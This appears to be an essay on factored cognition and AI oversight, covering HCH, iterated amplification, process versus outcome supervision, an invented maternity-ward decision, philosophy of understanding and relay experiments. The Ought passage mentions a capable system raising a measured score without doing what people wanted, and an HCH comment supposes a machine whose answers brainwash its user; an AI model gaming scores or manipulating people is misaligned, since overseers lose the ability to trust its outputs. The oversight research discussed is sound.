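# Does understanding each step of a divided task give understanding of the whole decision?

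## How a hard decision is divided into steps people can judge

Factored cognition means solving or judging a hard task by dividing it into small, mostly self-contained questions, each of which a person can answer with little context. Researchers in AI safety took up the idea because an AI system's advice may be too complex for the person who must approve it. Without a good way to check the advice, that person can only accept it on faith or reject it on suspicion. Dividing the advice lets people check it one piece at a time. This leaves open whether someone who understands every piece also understands the whole decision, a question that matters most to the person who must approve it.

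Software reviewers already face this problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Earlier work on AI oversight mostly anticipated output too difficult for any expert to follow. Bodkin and colleagues expect reviewers to be overwhelmed by the volume of output long before it becomes that difficult, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They conclude that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. That is probably too strong, since a reviewer who runs good tests can have excellent reasons to approve code they have never read, even though they could not explain it to anyone.

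### Question trees

A non-profit called Ought ran a research project on dividing up thought in this way. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes work by contributors "who don't know the big picture" and introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer questions, and you can hand tasks to 100 assistants, each as capable and motivated as you are. Each assistant also has only 15 minutes of their own time, but they work so fast that you see their answers at once. Together you put in about 25 hours of thought. If each assistant has 100 assistants of their own, the total comes to about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody has thought for longer than 15 minutes.

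The questions form a tree. The original question is at the root, and below it are sub-questions that would help to answer it. Below those are narrower questions, down to the leaves, which someone can answer directly from a document, a calculation or common knowledge. Working back up from the leaves, someone then infers the answer to each question from the answers to its sub-questions. Each of these inferences is called a join. A step is one question with its answer, as shown to the person who judges it. The overseer is that person, or a model standing in for them.

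*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a tree of questions for choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The main question divides into which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks each one carries. Usefulness divides into the needs of particular groups of riders, the likely demand and the general performance of the system. Estimating demand divides into measuring current use, correcting for measurement errors and extrapolating the trend. A clerk could extrapolate the trend in a spreadsheet without knowing that the city was choosing between two designs.

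Combining the answers in this example requires value judgements as well as arithmetic. Someone has to decide how much a cost today should count against a cost in twenty years, and how much risk the city will accept. Christiano and colleagues place these judgements in the step where answers are combined. An overseer who sees only the questions that aren't divided further will therefore miss much of what makes the decision contestable.

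They also point out that the person dividing a task need not read everything. A question about a hundred-page design document may depend on the whole document, yet a person may be able to split it into questions about smaller and smaller parts of the text until each depends on a few isolated facts. This makes the method attractive for tasks that one person could not do alone. It also means that a tree of questions can produce an answer without anyone considering the whole case. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that complex cognitive tasks in general can be solved by dividing them this way, and experimenters have since tested it on people.

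### From HCH to iterated amplification

How far could such a tree go, if its builders had no limits on time or staff? Paul Christiano, the researcher behind much of this work, gave the question a precise form under his forum name. paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that he first published in January 2016, asks the reader to picture a man named Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. The name HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the definition contains itself in the same way:

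HCH(Q) = the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can put further questions to HCH.

Readers of the post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of Hughs grows forever and no question gets answered. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh needs a policy of answering whatever he can himself and dividing anything too complicated into simpler questions. Another, cousin_it, worried that many machines might satisfy the definition, including one whose answers brainwash Hugh into repeating them. paulfchristiano accepted the point. When the chain of questions never ends, more than one machine can satisfy the definition, and ruling out the bad ones takes extra work.

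In a finite version of the tree with ten levels, where each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions of the level below, the total is about 1.1 billion days of work. When asked what such a tree could do, Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. His questioner objected that one day is not long enough to become fluent in calculus. If Christiano's guess is right, the tree would produce general relativity even though no one in it had spent more than a day on physics.

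Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, but iterated amplification is a training scheme meant to approximate it by repeatedly amplifying and distilling.

To amplify, a person H takes a question Q, puts a series of sub-questions to copies of the current model X, and uses their replies to compose an answer A. To distil, the developers train X on these pairs of questions and answers, so that X learns to give directly an answer that took H and the copies several exchanges. They then repeat the process with the improved X as the helper. At the start X answers at random, so H works unaided and can answer only the easiest questions. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can answer slightly harder questions by dividing them into easy ones. X learns these answers too, and H can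 move on to harder questions still. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

In practice a person could not do all of this, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model on records of H at work to predict how H would divide a question and combine the answers. That model then generates the training data for X, so a machine imitating H does most of the dividing and combining.

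Their 2018 experiments were an early test of whether the training loop works at all. They used five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points or working out the value of a variable after a chain of assignments. In another of the five, the model is given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after k shuffles. The question of where an item lands after ten shuffles can be divided into where it lands after five and where an item starting from that place lands after five more. An odd number of shuffles requires one additional shuffle, which the system can look up.

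A hard-coded algorithm did the dividing in all five tasks, and no person took part. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the dividing algorithm, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of worked examples. According to the paper, the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. Because there was no overseer, the experiments also couldn't show what one would come to understand.

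The division into steps is used only during training. The final model answers in its own way, which Christiano and colleagues expect will generally not mirror the structure used to train it. They count this as a strength, since solving a problem whole is often far more efficient than solving its parts separately. But a person who gets advice from the finished model gets no tree showing the reasons for it. Somebody would have to draw up a new tree, which might be a good argument for the advice without being a record of how the model arrived at it.

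Christiano does not seem to have promised that a lone user would understand the whole decision. In comments printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), he explains that the overseer in his scheme is a team of a human and AI systems, and that a human without that help "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all". He aimed for an AI system that tries to do what its users want, whether or not a user alone could understand it.

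According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), dividing tasks remains a core strategy in research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them. However, Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI company running such a protocol in production.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

All these schemes depend on a choice between outcome supervision, in which people judge a system's results, and process supervision, in which they judge the steps that led to those results. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the distinction formally for a system that produces a sequence of steps ending in a result. With outcome supervision, the learner sees the sequence and the result, and has to infer from many cases which steps were at fault. With process supervision, it also sees a label on every step, valid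 or invalid. Partial supervision falls between the two, with a label on every k-th step. Full labelling is the best way to assign blame and credit, but it takes a lot of work because an expert or a formal checker has to go through every step of every case.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. For many important decisions, the outcome arrives too late to learn from or never arrives in a form that anyone can measure. And a capable system trained to score well on a measured outcome may find ways to raise the score without doing what people wanted. Ought uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers had no earlier James Webb telescopes to judge by, but they expected this one to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Similarly, a business adviser trained on outcomes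 learns which product launches and hires made money in hindsight, while one trained on process learns to propose actions that look good in advance to a supervisor with the tools to examine them thoroughly.

The telescope analogy also assumes a lot, because the telescope's engineers understood both the modules and the plan that joined them, and the plan was probably the harder part.

The best evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared the two methods on a standard set of problems and found that training on steps gave significantly better performance, even when the researchers scored only the final answers. In algebra, a checker can label each line right or wrong without knowing where the solution is heading. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence comes mainly from mathematical reasoning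 and code, and that open-ended work often lacks such step labels. Public administration is open-ended work.

Teams also face steady pressure to go back to optimizing for outcomes. In Ought's description, a team starts with a sensible division of the task, tracks some overall measure of success, and then adjusts all the components together to improve that measure. Performance rises, but the components soon stop matching their labels. Judging each step is then no longer useful, because nobody can interpret the components one at a time.

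### An invented example: closing a maternity ward

The following case is invented. A health authority runs two maternity wards, a large one at Eastgate and a smaller one at Westbrook. An AI system has studied the records and advises the authority to close Westbrook and move its births to Eastgate. No one on the staff can absorb the full analysis, so the authority has the system lay out its case as 40 questions on safety, travel, staffing and cost. At the root stands the question of whether to close the Westbrook ward. Directly below it stand four others:

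- Would mothers and babies be at least as safe if all births took place at Eastgate?
- Could women who live near Westbrook reach Eastgate in time, at any hour and in any weather?
- Can the authority find enough midwives and doctors for two wards, or only for one?
- How much would the closure save, after the cost of the move?

Each of the four rests on nine narrower questions, which makes 36 leaves and 40 questions in all. Forty reviewers take one question each and have ten minutes to judge the system's answer. One reviewer on the travel branch is asked how long an ambulance takes from the most distant village to Eastgate on a winter night. The system's answer is 41 minutes. The reviewer checks the ambulance logs and the road data and confirms the answer. This is local understanding, which means grasping one step and why its answer is right given what the step shows. The reviewer does not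 learn why 41 minutes is good enough, or whether 50 would have saved the ward.

Four of the forty reviewers judge joins. Each sees nine leaf answers and decides whether the branch answer follows from them. A final join leads from the four branch answers to the advice to close Westbrook, and a director approves it by signing. All forty reviewers have said yes. Suppose the director also works through all forty of their steps before signing, at ten minutes each. After six hours and forty minutes, the director has understood and endorsed every one.

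Process supervision is a way of training systems, whereas the director has a single piece of advice to judge, but the same reasoning applies. The effects of the closure will take years to appear, and the authority will never see what would have happened if Westbrook had stayed open, so on the day of the decision people can judge only the steps.

The value of forty approvals depends partly on how the reviewers reach them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks resembling those of AI oversight. In one condition, a model divided each task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident of, which raters could accept or edit. The accuracy of the raters' majority answers rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions the model got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.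 Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference. Still, the ward's reviewers are in much the same position, because each looks at an answer the system has already supplied, and they may tend to go wrong where the system does.

### Four things a yes to every step might give

Once every step has been approved, the director might have a correct decision, good reason to trust it, an understanding of it, and the standing to answer for it. These often come together in ordinary life, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

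The decision is correct if closing Westbrook is the better course. That depends on the wards and the people who use them, not on anyone's state of mind, so someone tossing a coin could have made the same decision.

A person can have strong evidence that a decision is right while knowing very little about why it is right. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person questions a single AI model and accepts its claim only if the claim passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one in four, whatever happened earlier in the conversation, a false claim passes five checks with a probability of at most (1/4)^5, which is less than one in a thousand. (The person may also carry out a check wrongly, and the protocol sets a separate bound for that.) When a claim passes, the person has strong grounds for believing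 it, even if the model's inner workings stay entirely hidden and the person has no idea what makes the claim true. The director could be in the same position if the authority had used forty-step reviews many times and they had nearly always turned out well.

Understanding the whole decision also requires understanding why the system reached this decision and not another, including what would have changed it. Suppose that a week after the signing the government offers to pay for twelve extra midwives at Westbrook. A director who understands the decision can say whether the offer is a reason to reconsider it, or at least which of the four branches the offer affects and how much that branch mattered to the outcome. If the director merely has good reason to trust the decision, the case has to go back through the system. Understanding a decision does not guarantee that it is correct, since a historian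 may understand why a government made a disastrous choice.

Answerability means being able, and rightly expected, to give the reasons for a decision and respond to objections. The director is expected to do this because of the position, but holding the position and signing the decision don't make the director able to do it. At a public meeting in Westbrook, someone will ask why the ward could not have stayed open for low-risk births. Saying that every step was checked doesn't answer that question, even if it is true.

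Bodkin and colleagues propose a test for the ability in AI research. Auditors pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. If they cannot, work on it stops until they can. The test applies to the group, because Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for every aspect of a large piece of research. They ask only that at least one responsible person understand each key aspect. By that standard, the director and the forty reviewers might pass as a group, provided that one of them could defend the last step, from the four branch answers to the closure.

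## What it takes to understand a decision, and the argument from steps to whole

Someone who has checked forty answers about two maternity wards knows forty things about them, but whether that person also understands why one of the wards should close depends on what understanding is. Most modern philosophers neglected that question and studied knowledge instead, until several took it up again at the end of the twentieth century.

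Philosophers who write about understanding often use a house fire as an example. A fire marshal traces the fire to faulty wiring and tells the owner, who tells their young daughter. The daughter knows that the wiring caused the fire, but she can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire or say whether newer wiring would have prevented it. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that the marshal understands why the house burned down and the daughter doesn't, even though both would name the same cause.

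The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several accounts of what the daughter lacks. Jonathan Kvanvig emphasises "the grasping of relations between items of information", which combines the items into one body. Stephen Grimm thinks of those relations as a map of dependence, with points that can take different values and arrows that show which points affect which others. Someone who has grasped the map can work out what would change, and what would stay the same, if one value were different. Catherine Elgin stresses the ability to handle new cases. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one.

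Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of control over reasons. People who understand why something is so can explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case. One of her examples is the claim that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. I might accept that whole claim, including the "because", on the word of someone I trust, and still have only a vague idea of how owing help makes giving right.

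Understanding a decision, then, means grasping how it depends on the considerations behind it. Feeling that you understand it is not enough. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can satisfy people completely, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't. After six hours and forty minutes with the case for closing Westbrook, the director would probably feel that they understood it, so a useful test has to ask for something they could get wrong.

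### Which finding would reverse the advice?

Suppose someone asks the director which finding would have reversed the advice if it had come out the other way. To answer, the director has to know how the advice depends on the findings, which a list of the findings doesn't show.

A simplified version of the ward's last join shows why. Treat each of the four branch answers as a yes or a no. Eastgate is safe enough, women can reach it in time, the authority can't find staff for two wards, and the closure would save a lot of money. The reviewers have confirmed all four, and the system advises closure. At least two sensible rules would lead from these findings to that advice:

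- **The staffing rule:** close Westbrook if Eastgate is safe enough and within reach, and the authority can't staff two wards.
- **The savings rule:** close Westbrook if Eastgate is safe enough and within reach, and the authority either can't staff two wards or would save a lot of money.

Suppose the government's twelve extra midwives would be enough to staff both wards, and closing Westbrook would still save a lot of money. Westbrook would stay open under the staffing rule but close under the savings rule, in which case the staffing shortage was never essential to the decision. The people of Westbrook would regard these as very different decisions, but a director who has confirmed only that closure follows from the four findings can't tell which one they have signed.

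Four yes-or-no findings can combine in 16 ways, and the director has approved the advice for one of them. A rule has to give an answer for all 16, so 32,768 (2^15) different rules agree with what the director approved. Common sense eliminates nearly all of them, but both the staffing rule and the savings rule remain, because reasonable authorities could adopt either.

To pass this test, the director has to be able to consider findings in combination. Under the savings rule, the staffing finding and the savings finding are each enough to close the ward, so reversing only one changes nothing. A director who tried them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, although reversing both would keep the ward open. The director doesn't need to know every threshold exactly. A director who can say that travel time would have become decisive at around fifty minutes understands a good deal about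 the decision.

### Three claims about who understands

Three claims sound alike and are easy to confuse: each step is understood by someone, one person understands every step, and one person understands the whole decision.

Every book in a library may have had a reader although nobody has read them all. In the same way, forty reviewers can each understand only one step of a decision. This is usual in a large question tree. Whether the team as a whole could understand something that none of its members does is a separate question.

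The reviewers could tell the director what they have understood, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about how far understanding can be passed on this way. If you tell me that the next train arrives at 4:15, I know it too, but Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding doesn't pass from speaker to hearer like that. A teacher can explain how diabetes works without the students grasping it as the teacher does. Grimm replies that understanding sometimes passes quite easily. If I ask why you are late and you say "traffic", I understand at once, because I already know how traffic delays people. On that view, a reviewer could pass on an understanding of the ambulance times to a director who already knew a lot about obstetric emergencies, but a director who didn't would learn only that the figure of 41 minutes had been confirmed.

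The director in the ward example works through all forty steps personally rather than relying on being told about them, so one person understands every step. But that person may not understand the whole decision, because the staffing rule and the savings rule are both still possible.

A person can also understand the whole decision without understanding every step. A director who had never opened the ambulance logs could discuss the offer of twelve midwives sensibly if they knew that the advice depended on staffing, and why. They would rely on other people for the facts, as nearly everyone who makes large decisions does.

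### The argument in five premises

Suppose the authority claims that its director, having approved every step, can answer for the closure. Spelled out, the argument for that claim needs five premises:

1. One person understands and endorses every step.
2. If every step is right, the whole is right.
3. The steps shown are those on which the decision rests.
4. To understand all the steps and joins is to understand the whole.
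5. Whoever understands and endorses a decision can answer for it.

If all five premises hold, the person who understands and endorses every step can answer for the composed decision. Premises 1 and 4 give them understanding of the whole. Premise 2 allows them to move from endorsing the steps to endorsing the decision. Premise 3 ensures that what they understand and endorse is the decision the authority is actually taking, and by premise 5, someone who understands and endorses that decision can answer for it.

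Premise 1 is true in the ward example only by assumption. It is usually false elsewhere, since people divide large tasks because no one has time for all the parts. Premise 2 holds for a valid proof, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. It can fail in an argument for closing a ward, because a reviewer may be right to approve an answer that is only probably true, and small doubts about forty answers can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

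Premise 3 concerns the relation between the tree and what it represents. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, and a person who studies it comes to understand the streets if the map is accurate. A tree of forty questions is also a vehicle. If the system's advice depended on something else, such as a pattern of past closures in its records, the director would understand an argument for closing Westbrook without understanding why the system advised it. The director might still base a decision on that argument. Premise 3 would then be true of the director's own decision but false of the system's advice.

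A harder case is a tree that someone drew up only to persuade the director but that happens to be accurate. Kvanvig holds that an accurate grasp that fits a person's evidence can amount to understanding even if it came about by luck. Duncan Pritchard disagrees. He thinks a story meant to deceive doesn't give understanding even if it happens to be true. If Pritchard is right, the director needs to know something about where the tree came from as well as whether its answers are correct.

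Linda Zagzebski gives Premise 5 some support by linking understanding to the ability to state one's reasons. A skilled chicken-sexer can know that a chick is female without being able to say how they know. It would be much odder to say that someone understood the American Civil War but couldn't explain anything about it. But Grimm thinks people can also understand something without being able to explain it. If so, a director might see how the decision fits together and still explain it badly at the public meeting.

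Premise 4 takes the argument from the parts to the whole. Philosophers and mathematicians discussed versions of this premise long before anyone proposed supervising an AI system.

### Running through the chain

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of the 1620s, René Descartes recommends reducing obscure propositions step by step to simpler ones, then working back up from the simplest to the rest. This method closely resembles a question tree. He compares a long deduction to a chain. We can't take in all the links at a glance, but we know that the last is connected to the first if we have followed them in order and remember that each joins the next.

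Descartes qualifies this apparent endorsement of premise 4 in Rule VII. Even if he has learnt how a magnitude A is related to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, he writes, "I do not on this account see the relation between A and E." His remedy is to run through the relations several times without a break, until he can pass from the first to the last so quickly that he leaves almost nothing to memory and seems to see the whole at once.

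The two passages are consistent if being certain that a chain holds is different from seeing how its ends are related. Checking each link gives the certainty. Seeing how A relates to E also requires running through the chain in one's own head, so forty reviewers can't do it for the director.

Rule XI adds an arithmetical example of what this further work can reveal. Take the series 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, in which each number is double the last (the numbers are supplied here for illustration). Each ratio between neighbours is as easy to grasp as any other. If you have only 3 and 12 and want the number between them, you must think about two ratios together, and the answer is √(3 × 12) = 6. If you have 3 and 24 and want the two numbers between them, you must think about three ratios together and take a cube root. Finding the three numbers between 3 and 48 is easier than finding those two, because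 four ratios divide into two pairs. The middle number is √(3 × 48) = 12, and then √(3 × 12) = 6 and √(12 × 48) = 24.

Christiano and colleagues' toy system used the same method when it divided ten shuffles into five and five. Someone who checked the three square roots would correctly approve each one but could easily miss why the longer series was the simpler problem. Descartes thought learning to notice such things was the main benefit of running through the whole, because it prepares the mind for new problems.

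His remedy works better for ratios between magnitudes than for a decision about maternity wards. Ratios combine by multiplication, so anyone who holds them all in mind can work out the ratio of A to E. Minutes in an ambulance, midwives and money can't be combined until someone decides how much each one matters, and going through the forty steps faster won't settle that. Descartes also suggests sorting items into classes when there are too many to survey, so that a person can deal with a few groups instead of many particulars. This advice may help the director more, and a question tree already follows it. Nobody can hold 36 leaf answers in mind at once, but a director can hold four branch answers and look below them when there is a reason to.

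### Checking a proof and understanding it

The mathematician Henri Poincaré (1905) argues in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics* that checking each step of a proof is not enough to understand it. He imagines a logician who divides a proof into many elementary operations and confirms that each is correct. Even a reader who has memorised all the operations and can repeat them in the inventor's order, he says, will still miss what makes the proof a unity. He compares such people to a naturalist who has studied the elephant only through a microscope.

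Poincaré uses chess to explain what is missing. A spectator who knows how the pieces move can confirm that every move is legal, but that knowledge is worth very little. Understanding the game means knowing why the player moved one piece and not another that the rules also allowed. Similarly, logic offers mathematicians many safe paths, and to choose one they need some way of seeing the end from afar. Poincaré called this faculty intuition, and thought that readers also need it to understand why the inventor chose a particular path.

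"Intuition" is a vague term for this, and Hamami and Morris (2024) give a more definite account in *Understanding in mathematics*. They argue that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. Their account draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how agents plan. A reader who has the plan can see what each part of the proof is for. Hamami and Morris also argue that their account can be used to diagnose where a reader's understanding fails and to suggest a way to repair it.

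At Westbrook, a reviewer who confirms the ambulance time is like someone checking that a chess move is legal. The reviewer can't learn from that step why the system considered night-time journeys in winter, or why none of the forty questions was about keeping Westbrook open for low-risk births. All forty answers could be correct even if the case left out the option residents most wanted. A mathematician who has only checked a proof can still rely on the theorem, and Poincaré agreed that only logic gives certainty, but the director needs more than certainty about each step at the public meeting.

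### Writing the join down as another step

If the reviewers haven't considered whether the four branch answers justify closure, the authority can add that as one more question and have someone approve it. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, published a short dialogue showing why writing down whatever is missing can't be the whole solution.

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, begins with two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

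(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has him write C in his notebook, but still won't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, and Achilles has to add E. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand such statements, and the Tortoise says there are several million to come.

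The usual lesson, according to Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, is that Achilles needs the Tortoise to grant a rule of inference, modus ponens, which takes a person from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Accepting the rule as one more sentence on the list isn't enough, because a person still has to apply it. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress to argue about intelligence in general. If every intelligent act first required an intelligent act of theorising, no one could ever begin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, he concluded that nobody can define knowing how to do something in terms of knowing that something is so.

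Suppose the authority adds a forty-first question, asking whether Westbrook should close if the four branch answers are right, and a reviewer says yes. The director now has five approved answers instead of four, and still has to put them together. A forty-second question about whether those five justify closure would leave the director in the same position. At some point a person has to draw the conclusion from the reasons, an ability Hills counts as part of understanding.

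Carroll's regress shows only that understanding a join can't consist in agreeing to a sentence about it. A director could therefore have a record of forty-one approvals, or a thousand and one, without ever having put the answers together. The regress doesn't refute premise 4, since most readers easily draw the conclusion about the triangle, and the director may well be able to draw the one about the ward.

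### The case for premise 4

Some philosophers think that understanding requires nothing beyond knowledge. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, describes a prominent view, with roots in Aristotle, that someone who knows an eclipse occurred comes to understand why by learning its cause. Kareem Khalifa describes the abilities involved in understanding as "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test explanations and discard the bad ones. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same cognitive abilities as ordinary knowledge. If these philosophers are right, the daughter in the story of the house fire simply knows too little, and someone who knew every step and how the steps fit together would need nothing more to understand the whole decision.

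On their view, the director must still be able to track the facts, which Sullivan points out is required even for ordinary knowledge. I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have got the colour right had it been green. Likewise, the director knows that the advice depends on the staffing shortage only if they would have believed otherwise had the system been following the savings rule. A director who merely approved the last join would have approved it under either rule, and so does not know that the advice depends on the shortage.

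The better defence of premise 4 is that a person who approves a join without knowing which rule it follows hasn't understood that join. Someone who understands it can say how the answer above would change if the answers below were different. A director who understood every join this way could work out on paper whether a change to any leaf would alter its branch answer, and whether that would alter the advice, without needing Descartes's feeling of seeing everything at once. Poincaré's complaint has a similar answer. A reader can learn why the system took this path if each join also shows which alternatives the system considered and why it set them aside.

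On this reading, dividing the decision makes it far easier to understand. If all 36 leaf answers are yes or no, they can combine in 2^36 (about 69 billion) ways, too many for anyone to check the advice for each one. With the tree, the director needs one rule for each of the four branches, covering 2^9 (512) combinations per branch, and one for the final join, covering 16. The five rules cover 2,064 cases in all, and a few sentences may be enough to state them, since a sentence such as "travel counts as safe unless the ambulance takes more than 45 minutes or the road floods" covers many combinations.

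The saving depends on each leaf affecting the advice only through its own branch, which is often not the case in real decisions. The twelve midwives would ease the staffing shortage, but they might also make Westbrook safer and change what the closure would save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a small dependence map from work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues in which one variable affects another both directly and through a third. A tree that puts each question under only one other can't show both routes. Unless someone marks the connection, a director could understand every join and still expect the midwives to affect only one branch.

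Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for a tree in which the rule is written at each join and the builders have marked the connections between branches. The director's forty steps included neither rules nor marked connections, since each reviewer had ten minutes to decide whether one answer followed from the answers below it. Even with a better tree, the director would have to put the rules together, and we would need experiments to learn whether people who understand all the parts usually manage to do that.

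## Experiments with people who each see only part of a task

In the experiments closest to factored cognition, researchers divided tasks among people, or between people and an AI model, and checked whether the combined answer was right. They didn't test whether anyone could explain the answer or say what would have changed it, so the results can't show whether understanding the parts gives understanding of the whole. But they show which steps people tend to misjudge, and what gets overlooked when nobody looks at everything together.

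### The hypothesis, and two ways to test it

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can solve complex cognitive tasks by dividing them into subtasks, and dividing those again, until every subtask is self-contained, open to inspection and easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the larger task. For example, someone could solve a self-contained part of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it is about physics. Few teams work like this. The engineers who design an electric car's battery are specialists, but they know they are helping to build a car.

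Ought sometimes asks only that the subtasks be "mostly independent". At Westbrook, how long an ambulance journey takes is a self-contained question. Whether nine findings about travel show that "women can reach Eastgate in time" is only mostly self-contained, because the answer also depends on how much risk the authority will accept.

Some problems divide very cleanly. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. Let W(n, k) be the number of ways to make n from numbers no larger than k. Every such sum either contains k or doesn't. If it doesn't, it uses only numbers up to k − 1. If it does, removing one k leaves a sum that makes n − k. So:

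W(n, k) = W(n, k − 1) + W(n − k, k).

Applying this rule repeatedly reduces the problem to trivial cases and gives W(100, 99) = 190,569,291. Someone asked for W(60, 40) along the way could work it out without knowing that the original problem was about 100. But a person who saw only W(60, 40) would have had little reason to look for the rule. Somebody had to think about the whole problem to find a good way of dividing it.

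Solving a task in pieces is harder than judging a solution in pieces, partly because the people solving it must find a way to divide the task before they can answer the parts. People judging a solution are given both the division and the answers, and only have to say whether each step is right. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 3,233 takes a while, but anyone can check that 53 × 61 does. The director and the forty reviewers at Westbrook only have to judge, while iterated amplification also needs people who can find the divisions.

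### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber led an experiment, with input from Ought's staff, in which people wrote programs in relay. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. The first player received a problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Ten minutes later, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. The relay ended when someone found an answer the website accepted.

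The experiment had 103 volunteers. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work between them and solved four.

That result is poor, though not quite as poor as it sounds. Goldhaber's team estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) for each of the 40 problems, and only 25 problems had more than five players. Many relays therefore stopped around or before the point where a single programmer might have finished. On one problem, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure.

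Goldhaber and his co-author Owain Evans mainly concluded that inexperienced players are probably less efficient working in relay than alone on this kind of problem. But they hadn't rigorously compared the two, and they thought players might improve as they learned how to divide problems and coordinate. A small number of volunteers also did much of the work, spread thinly over many problems.

One player later recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes on everything people had tried but no clear next step, and that reading them took the whole ten-minute turn. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer could finish in one turn without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also began marking their notes with brackets and strikethroughs to show their successors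 what to skip, and spent some turns only tidying up.

The longest relay had 41 players. They had to write a program to count the numbers, up to a certain size, that use every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Such a program can keep track of the digits each number has used so far. One line of the players' code recorded the first digit as unused, and that line was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the relay's failure.

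Anyone in the relay could have read that line, but to recognise it as a mistake they needed to know what the record was for and how the rest of the program used it. Ten minutes was too short to learn this in a program of that size. The website checked only the final number, so nobody measured how well any player understood the program. But the bug suggests that sometimes a person can't judge even one line without understanding much of the surrounding program.

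The relay was also a loose test of the hypothesis, because it limited players' time but let everyone open the original problem and all the notes. In Ought's 2019 experiments with its own software, Mosaic, people saw only their own question. Ought also tended to choose very hard tasks, so failure would have proved little, although success would have been impressive. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would to solve one hard problem, and might need 1,500 players. Since even a sympathetic observer like Shah expected a bad result, getting one shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

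### What happens when a crowd follows a plan

Crowdsourcing researchers had been dividing work among strangers for years before the relay. On paid platforms, a requester posts small jobs for workers who may know nothing about the larger project. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a study of how to split up work for language models, reviews what these researchers learned.

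About 30% of crowdworkers' submissions are low quality, according to an estimate cited in this 2023 paper, and small changes in the instructions alter what workers do. To cope with these problems, researchers developed workflows, fixed plans that break a task into a series of tiny jobs.

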